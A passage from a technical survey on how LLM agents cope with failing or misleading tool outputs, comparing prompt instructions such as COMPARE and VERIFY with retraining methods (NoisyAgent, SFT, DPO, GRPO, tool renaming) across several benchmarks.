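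Training still helped in a second version where about half of the data had no disturbances, with 42.6% accuracy on runtime failures. Using a larger model without this training did not narrow the gap, which was 29.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 37.7 points for Qwen3-32B.

A separate experiment tested whether training on other disturbances helps with the misleading tool descriptions in the "reward" category. The model trained on clean data succeeded in 18.8% of these cases. Training on only the observation and action disturbances raised this to 23.0%, and including misleading descriptions in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. Training on the other disturbances thus produced a little over a third of the gain achieved by including misleading descriptions. Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest that closing the remaining gap on runtime failures may require training with actual error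 responses and a reward for good retries.

### Training with noisy users and tools

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, put failures directly into training. Their method, NoisyAgent, covers longer tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and makes many tool calls. It adds two sources of trouble, or noise:

- User noise makes the customer vague, inconsistent or long-winded, without changing what the customer needs.
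- Tool noise replaces some tool returns with errors, truncated results, misleading data or results padded with unnecessary detail.

A language model generates the noise, but only for some of the attempts at each task. In the lamp order, four attempts might use a working inventory API and four might get errors from it. NoisyAgent calculates advantages separately for the two sets.

Suppose that three of the four clean attempts succeed, but only one of the four noisy ones does. If GRPO pooled all eight, every success would have an advantage of +1. When it calculates advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts, the noisy success gets +1.73 and each clean success gets only +0.58. The model therefore learns more from a success under noise, which is harder to achieve. Each noisy failure also gets a smaller penalty (−0.58) than the clean failure (−1.73).

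Training begins without noise. The software tracks the difference in success rate between clean and noisy attempts. When the gap falls below five percentage points, the noise becomes more severe and affects more attempts, up to half of them. Chen and colleagues also discard groups in which every attempt received the same reward, because the model learns nothing from them.

They tested the agents on customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, and on noisy versions of these tasks from *AgentNoiseBench* (2026). NoisyAgent builds on GSPO, a variant of GRPO, and the baseline is GSPO without noise in training. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the six types of service, such as retail and food delivery.

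| Model and test | Untrained | RL without noise | NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, noisy | 14.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean | 19.3 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, noisy | 21.5 | 27.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, clean | 28.7 | 35.9 | 37.7 |

Training with noise raised success on noisy tasks by about four to five points compared with ordinary RL. Accuracy on clean tasks also rose, by one to two points. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise works like extra difficulty and discourages habits that depend on perfect conditions.

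As with ToolRL-DR, ordinary RL widened the performance gap between clean and disturbed tasks, and training with disturbances narrowed it again. For the 8B model, the gap was 4.5 points before training, 6.5 after ordinary RL and 4.1 with NoisyAgent. But here ordinary RL still improved performance on noisy tasks considerably, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' experiment it made the model worse at handling runtime failures.

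### How much noise to use

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the 8B model on food delivery. The proportion of noisy attempts made a large difference.

| Training | Noisy tasks | Clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| RL without noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| RL with noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| RL with some noisy attempts, fixed severity | 20.00% | 21.50% |
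| Full NoisyAgent | 21.50% | 22.25% |

When every attempt included noise, the model lost most of the benefit of RL, even on noisy tasks. Mixing in clean attempts mattered much more than gradually increasing the severity, which added only 1.5 points on noisy tasks. ToolRL-DR worked well with a disturbance in every example, possibly because its tasks are short and the correct call is always available. In a long conversation with constant noise, successful attempts may be too rare for GRPO to learn from, though Chen and colleagues do not report how often every attempt in a group failed.

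The change in behaviour also differed from the persistence in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. After NoisyAgent training, the 8B model made fewer tool calls per conversation on noisy retail tasks (11.4, down from 13.9) but wrote about twice as much text in its replies. In one conversation with HTTP 429 errors and corrupted fields, the untrained model confirmed which items the customer wanted to return, then began recommending desk lamps and never processed the return. The trained model completed it. Chen and colleagues found that in 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the trained model completed, the untrained model had likewise gathered the information but not taken the final action.

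The method requires a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues used 32 H800 GPUs for the 8B model and 64 for the 32B model, and each run took about three to five days. That is at least 2,300 GPU-hours for the smaller model. Zhou and colleagues needed about 19 GPU-hours, on less powerful hardware, for each of their 3B models.

### Untrained failures and silent errors

NoisyAgent's results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar failures than ToolRL-DR's. *AgentNoiseBench* simulates failed calls, inconsistent responses and partial results, which are close to the tool noise in training. The training tasks also came from the same types of service as the tests. The baselines shared this advantage but had not been trained with the noise. Chen and colleagues also do not report results for user noise and tool noise separately, so some of the improvement may come from handling vague customers better.

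There is even less evidence that RL helps with silent errors. Fission-GRPO always gives the model an error message, and every runtime failure in AgentRobustBench is explicit. Zhou and colleagues list plausible wrong data and stale results as topics for future versions. NoisyAgent trains on misleading tool outputs, but *AgentNoiseBench* keeps its tasks solvable, and the published scores do not show how often an agent detected false data. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a GRPO run did not make the model any less likely to adopt corrupted tool outputs.

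## Prompts and retraining compared on the same tests

Gains from prompting and training are hard to compare across studies because nearly every study used its own failures, models and definition of success. In direct comparisons by Lewandowska and by Su and colleagues, training helped more than prompting, but neither study reported separate results for plausible wrong data. Yang and colleagues tested both methods on such data, using the same questions and the same kind of corrupted search results.

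### Fourteen models and three tools

The researchers gave 14 models three kinds of task:

- Web search. The agent answered 418 factual questions from FreshQA, a set that labels each question by how quickly its answer changes.
- Sub-agent. The agent summarized three named papers or novels with the help of a second agent that reported on one document at a time. It never saw the documents themselves.
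- Code executor. The agent solved 300 arithmetic problems, such as a logarithm to three decimal places.

They then corrupted only the part of each tool's output that mattered for the answer. For web search, a language model rewrote the results so that a false answer fitted the surrounding text. For the question "Who is chancellor of Germany?", the plausible version named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, the unrelated version gave "11", the answer to a different question, and a third version gave an invented name. For the code executor, software multiplied every number in the output by a fixed factor and reversed the sign in half of the problems. For the sub-agent, they replaced a main claim in the summary with a false one.

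The table shows averages over the 14 models for the plausible version, including the override rate (adoption on questions the model can answer by itself).

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered "Albert II" when given the corrupted results. The GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems on their own. With a faulty executor, they repeated the executor's wrong number on about half or more of the problems they could solve.

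Newer and larger models also adopted false answers. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so in 49% to 59% of the runs where they received one. Errors accumulated when a task needed two tools. Six models that had to look up a fact and then calculate with it were right about 98% of the time if both tools returned correct results, but only 20% to 26% of the time if both returned wrong ones.

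### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

Agents often noticed that something was wrong. Two Qwen reasoning models provide their full reasoning text, which the researchers checked in runs where the models adopted a false value. In the arithmetic runs, the models mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time. These figures include remarks about rounding or formatting, but the models also wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64% of these runs.

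In search, they mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% of adopting runs, and mentioned the correct answer in 18% and 29%. The figures for the GPT models were much lower, but their developer publishes only summaries of their reasoning.

Only 4.2% of final answers that contained a false search result or number included a warning to the user. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B. Excluding that model, the figure was 1.5%.

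A model that has already written down the correct number has the evidence it needs but fails to use it. Either a prompt or retraining might fix this kind of failure.

In the arithmetic test, the framing of the task seemed to matter a good deal. When the same wrong numbers were in the user's message instead of a tool return, six models adopted them in 1.8% of cases, down from 40.2%. However, the task also changed, because the prompt in the tool condition told the agent to solve the problem with the tool, while in the other condition the agent had no tool and had to answer by itself. In search, putting the false results in the user's message did not help (77.4%, compared with 75.4%).

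### Three instructions

Yang and colleagues tested three additions to the system prompt on six of the models. In the search task, the instructions were roughly as follows:

- COMPARE: identify the claim on which the answer depends, and compare the search result with prior knowledge and the constraints of the task.
- VERIFY: if a result conflicts with prior knowledge or those constraints, send one substantially different query that looks for independent counterevidence.
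- DISCLOSE: if the evidence is inconsistent, tell the user what the competing claims are, which one the answer uses, and why.

Each cell of the table shows clean accuracy first and then the adoption rate.

| Tool | No instruction | COMPARE | VERIFY | DISCLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2%, 75.4% | 90.9%, 67.6% | 94.2%, 70.0% | 93.3%, 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1%, 39.0% | 63.7%, 29.3% | 69.9%, 35.2% | 66.4%, 38.0% |
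| Code executor | 99.8%, 40.2% | 100.0%, 31.2% | 99.9%, 30.4% | 99.9%, 38.6% |

COMPARE reduced adoption the most in search and with the sub-agent, but it also lowered clean accuracy in both. VERIFY barely lowered clean accuracy, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a practical starting point, but agents with this instruction still adopted 70% of the false search results they received.

One reason may be that the model had no independent source to check against. The researchers rewrote the results of every search, so a second query returned the same false answer, and a second request to the sub-agent returned the same summary. VERIFY might work better with an independent source, but this experiment did not test that.

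COMPARE helped most where the model was likely to know the answer. It cut adoption from 72.6% to 60.0% on facts that never change, but only from 80.3% to 76.0% on fast-changing facts. This fits the argument that an instruction cannot replace missing evidence.

The best wording also depended on the model. In the arithmetic task, VERIFY cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3%, while COMPARE cut it only to 53.3%. COMPARE worked better for GPT-5.4-mini, cutting its rate from 48.8% to 23.7%, while VERIFY cut it only to 41.3%.

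The averages for search somewhat overstate the effect of the instructions, because the adoption rate covers only runs in which the agent received the false answer, and the instructions changed which runs those were. With COMPARE, GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1% overall, but only from 70.2% to 67.1% on the 316 questions where it received the false answer both with and without the instruction. When questions were matched this way, the average reduction over six models was 5.3 points for COMPARE (7.8 without matching), 4.0 for VERIFY and 2.9 for DISCLOSE.

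The researchers also attached reliability labels to the search results and told the models to take them into account. Labelling a result "low" reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, while "high" left it almost unchanged at 74.9%. Without the instruction, no label had a significant effect. These labels give models evidence that a general warning does not, but only if the search company knows which results are unreliable. All the labelled results were false, so the test could not determine whether a "low" label would make models reject correct ones.

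### Four ways of training

For the other remedy, the researchers trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B on questions that were not in the test. They used four recipes:

1. SFT on 194 successful runs with correct search results.
2. SFT on the same runs plus 64 in which Qwen3-30B had resisted a corrupted result.
3. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on 327 pairs of answers. In each pair, the two answers respond to the same corrupted result, and one resists it while the other adopts it. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the original model as a reference point. Unlike SFT, it therefore shows the model what to avoid as well as what to imitate.
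4. GRPO on 452 questions, each with one correct and one corrupted version of the search results. A correct final answer earned a reward in both versions.

Three of the six models in the prompt experiment were also retrained. The table shows the change in their adoption rate in percentage points, with the change in clean accuracy in brackets. A good remedy has a large negative number first and a number near zero in the brackets.

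| Remedy | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPARE | −8.3 (−19.2) | −11.9 (−0.7) | −0.4 (−0.7) |
| VERIFY | −6.2 (−0.5) | −11.3 (+0.3) | −0.3 (0.0) |
| DISCLOSE | −1.2 (−3.1) | −14.1 (−2.4) | +2.4 (+0.5) |
| SFT | −1.2 (−1.2) | +12.1 (−11.0) | −6.1 (−7.2) |
| SFT with resistance | −4.5 (−2.2) | +9.7 (−8.9) | +4.4 (−3.6) |
| DPO | −4.7 (−1.7) | −1.4 (−0.7) | −1.1 (−0.2) |
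| GRPO | −2.5 (−0.7) | +2.4 (+0.2) | +0.8 (0.0) |

Both kinds of SFT lowered clean accuracy in all three models, and both made GPT-OSS more likely to adopt false results. Adding examples of resistance did not reliably teach the models to resist. Qwen3-30B wrote all the transcripts, which may partly explain these results. Its own clean accuracy fell by only one or two points, while the other two models lost 4 to 11. Yang and colleagues did not test whether training each model on its own transcripts would have done less damage.

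DPO was the only recipe that reduced adoption in all three models, but by at most 4.7 points, and the reductions for GPT-OSS and Gemma were within the noise. GRPO largely preserved clean accuracy. It lowered adoption in Qwen and raised it slightly in the other two models, but none of these three changes was clearly different from zero.

A separate experiment that trained Gemma-4-12B with on-policy distillation had worse results. In this method, a model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to them. Clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%. The adoption rate rose by one to three points, although the trained models received a false result in at most 180 of the 418 test runs, compared with 359 before training. The models had apparently learned to search less rather than to judge the results better.

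### How far the comparison goes

On Qwen3-30B, VERIFY reduced adoption slightly more than any training recipe and lowered clean accuracy less, though the margins of error overlap. On Gemma-4-31B, only plain SFT reduced adoption by a sizeable amount, but its loss in clean accuracy was larger than its gain.

Prompting seems to work much better than retraining for GPT-OSS-20B, but the model's baseline is uncertain. Without any instruction or training, it adopted 81.4% of false results in the main experiment but 68.8% in the baseline runs for training. With the three instructions, it adopted between 67% and 69%, which would be almost no improvement on the lower baseline.

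Yang and colleagues state that the training baselines come from separate runs with stored search results, and that the two sets of figures need not match. This difference in set-up may not explain the whole effect of the prompts. When the researchers attached labels to the results without telling the model to consider them, GPT-OSS adopted 78% to 83%, close to the higher baseline. Without GPT-OSS, the average like-for-like reduction shrinks from 5.3 to 4.0 points for COMPARE and from 4.0 to 2.5 points for VERIFY.

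The experiment shows only that, for plausible errors in search results, a short instruction did about as well as several small training runs, and neither did very well. It does not show that retraining must fail, because no training run used more than 1,200 examples, the four main recipes changed only each model's attention layers, and all the training data came from search. The researchers did not test the trained models with the sub-agent or the code executor, where prompts had worked better, and they did not combine a trained model with an instruction.

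### When an instruction is worth its cost

The earlier formula for the share of wrong returns above which a warning pays off, *l*/(*g* + *l*), also applies here. In search, COMPARE cost 3.3 points of clean accuracy (*l*) and reduced adoption by 7.8 (*g*). If the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, the break-even point is

$$\frac{3.3}{7.8+3.3}\approx 30\%$$

With the like-for-like reduction of 5.3 points, it rises to 38%. Few developers would keep using a search tool that was wrong that often. These averages combine models with very different results.

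| Remedy and models | Loss in clean accuracy | Reduction in adoption | Break-even share of wrong returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPARE, all six models | 3.3 | 5.3 | 38% |
| COMPARE, Qwen3-30B | 19.2 | 8.3 | 70% |
| COMPARE, the other five | 0.1 | 4.7 | 2% |
| VERIFY, all six models | 0.1 | 4.0 | 2% |
| DPO, Qwen3-30B | 1.7 | 4.7 | 27% |

Qwen3-30B accounts for nearly all of the clean accuracy lost with the COMPARE instruction, falling from 90.7% to 71.5%. It also received the false answer in only 49% of the corrupted runs, down from 90%. It probably searched less and answered from memory more often, which would explain the lower accuracy, since it answers only 42% of the questions correctly without search. COMPARE barely changed the clean accuracy of the other five models. The losses of 0.1 points are too small to distinguish from zero, so the 2% figures mean only that the break-even point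 is low.

The break-even share also depends on how serious each mistake is. If adopting a false value does *k* times as much harm as losing a correct answer, the share is *l*/(*kg* + *l*). With *k* = 10, COMPARE's average break-even point falls from 38% to about 6%. A *k* of 10 could apply to an agent that spends money, while *k* is closer to 1 for an agent that answers casual questions.

### Lower adoption and correct answers

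The calculation so far assumes that every avoided adoption becomes a correct answer. But an agent that rejects a false value may give a different wrong answer or none at all. If only half of the avoided adoptions became correct answers, COMPARE's average break-even point would rise from 38% to 55%.

Yang and colleagues' experiments with activation steering show that the two measures can diverge widely. Steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it writes, without changing the prompt or weights. The researchers first found that a simple classifier could use these activations to identify, almost without error, whether a model had received a correct or a corrupted number from the code executor. They then steered three models in the direction associated with corrupted numbers.

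Mild steering reduced the share of false values that Qwen3-30B adopted from 58% to 45% and raised its correct answers from 23% to 29%. The strongest steering reduced adoption to 3%, but correct answers fell to 2% and clean accuracy fell from 100% to 10%. For Gemma-4-31B, mild steering reduced adoption from 28% to 25% and correct answers from 17% to 7%.

The adoption rate can also understate a benefit, because it leaves out runs in which the agent never received the false value. With COMPARE, Qwen3-30B's adoption rate for the false search answer fell only from 81.9% to 77.9%, but the share of all corrupted runs in which it gave that answer fell from 74% to 38%.

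*MemToC* (2026) sets a stricter standard for both prompts and fine-tuning. An intervention succeeds only if the model keeps more of its correct answers when the tool is wrong, with no detectable drop in how often it follows the tool when the tool is right. In half of the training examples, the tool returns the correct answer and the model should follow it. In the other half, the tool returns a plausible false answer that the model should reject. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' DPO pairs all contained corrupted results, so a model could satisfy them by distrusting search in general.

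### Why other studies report larger gains

Several studies report much larger gains than these, from prompts or from training. No experiment has isolated the effect of each difference between the studies, so the explanations below are inferences.

Much of the gap is probably due to how easy the errors were to notice. ToolMaze's hints multiplied Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on silent errors, but those errors, such as a negative price, could be detected by common sense. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models adopted obvious errors far less often than plausible ones, even without any special instruction. The 14 models adopted 68.0% of plausible search answers but only 12.6% of unrelated ones, such as "11" for the name of a chancellor. In arithmetic, they adopted 56.3% of plausible errors that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed.

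The agents in other studies also had alternatives to the faulty tool. ToolMaze often offers a working substitute for a failed tool, and a model that rejects a calculator's result can do the sum itself. In the search test, by contrast, every query led to the same false answer, and the average model answered only about half of the questions correctly without search.

In most of the successful training experiments, the tool reported an error. Fission-GRPO always trains the model on an error message, and every runtime failure in the ToolRL-DR test was explicit. These models had to learn a better response to an error they could already detect, whereas a model that receives a plausible but misleading search result must first recognize that something is wrong.

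Model size may also be part of the explanation. Fission-GRPO, ToolRL-DR and structured reflection all improved models with at most 8 billion parameters, which often started from very low scores, while Yang and colleagues trained models with 20 to 31 billion. This explanation is weaker than the others because PALADIN and NoisyAgent also improved models with about 32 billion parameters, and distillation failed on the smaller Gemma-4-12B.

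The amount of training data does not fully explain the differences in results. PALADIN used more than 50,000 transcripts, but Fission-GRPO used 630 examples, about as many as Yang and colleagues. The Fission-GRPO model may have learned more from its examples because it practised on its own recent mistakes, with an error message that helped to correct each one.

### Renaming tools, with and without fine-tuning

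A developer can also combine the two remedies. PALADIN achieved its best results with training and retrieved examples together, but the cleanest comparison comes from research on a different problem, choosing the right tool.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, observed that small models often call tools that do not exist, because the invented name resembles names they met in training. Their method, PA-Tool, renames the tools to suit the model:

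1. The model reads the description of a tool and proposes 32 names for it.
2. A program counts how many of the other proposals closely resemble each name.
3. The name with the most close neighbours replaces the original, and a dictionary links the two so that the software still runs the right tool.

If *s<sub>i</sub>* is a proposed name, *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another, and ℓ is the length of the longest proposal, the score is

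$$\phi(s_i)=\#\{\,j\neq i : d(s_i,s_j)\le 0.2\,\ell\,\}$$

PA-Tool is a prompt-only method because it changes only the names the model reads during a task. In one case, it renamed "DietTool" to "diet_insights". Preparing a whole set of tools took 8 to 16 seconds. The score is based on the idea that a model produces many variants of a name when the pattern is familiar from training. When the longest proposal has 15 characters, two names count as similar if they are at most three changes apart.

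Lee and colleagues used MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 tools, to compare renaming, SFT on about 2,500 examples, and both together. The table shows the average of MetaTool's four scores, which cover similar tools, tools for particular users, tasks that need several tools, and tasks with no suitable tool.

| Model | Neither | Renaming | SFT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
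| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.0% | 67.0% | 65.8% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.7% | 77.6% | 76.4% | 78.6% |

Renaming alone did better than SFT alone on all three models. Adding renaming to SFT improved each model's average performance, so training had not removed the models' preference for familiar names. For the two Qwen models, the combination was best overall.

For Llama, however, combining renaming with supervised fine-tuning was slightly worse than renaming alone. The difference comes from the tasks with no suitable tool. Renaming alone raised Llama's score on these from 55.1% to 67.2%, but with fine-tuning added the score was only 57.1%. Llama's fine-tuning also transferred poorly to RoTBench, a second benchmark with different tools. There Llama chose the right tool in 68.6% of cases with renaming alone, 65.7% with both methods and 61.0% with fine-tuning alone. Doubling the training data lowered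 the score for fine-tuning alone to 59.1%.

Combining better text with training can help, but the gains do not add up in full, and training can reduce the gain from better text. Larger models also have less to gain from renaming. Llama-3.3-70B's score on RoTBench fell from 75.2% to 74.3% with renamed tools. PA-Tool addresses mistakes by the caller, so these results provide little evidence about stale data or outages.

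### Choosing a remedy

The kind of failure is the best guide to what to try first. The table is a judgment based on the experiments in this and earlier sections, and no study has tested it as a whole.

| Failure | What to try first | What retraining might add |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty call by the agent | Familiar tool names, clear descriptions and specific error messages | Better corrections by small models |
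| Reported and transient | A note after the error that recommends a retry, if the call is safe to repeat | More reliable retries in models that ignore the note |
| Reported and permanent | A list of alternatives and a fixed format for reporting failure | Fewer loops and better switching, if the training includes permanent failures |
| Silent with visible signs | An instruction to check, tested on correct returns as well | A stronger link between noticing a conflict and acting on it, so far mostly a hope |
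| Silent and plausible | A second source or a check in the harness, with an instruction to act on the result | Little, on present evidence |

A developer who can only send text to a model has to rely on prompts and the harness. A developer with open weights can also train the model, but should use a prompted version of the same model as the baseline. Otherwise, they may train for a gain that a few sentences in the prompt would have produced. The comparison should include correct returns, because both COMPARE and SFT did damage that would not have shown up in a test with only corrupted returns.

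Volume of use affects both cost and risk. In the earlier cost example, an instruction cost as much as a training run only after more than a million tasks, so high volume is a reason to retrain mainly when retraining lets a cheaper model do the work.

Small losses also add up at high volume. If an agent answered 10,000 questions a day and 1% of its search results were wrong, then with COMPARE's average effects it would lose about 330 correct answers a day and avoid about five false ones.
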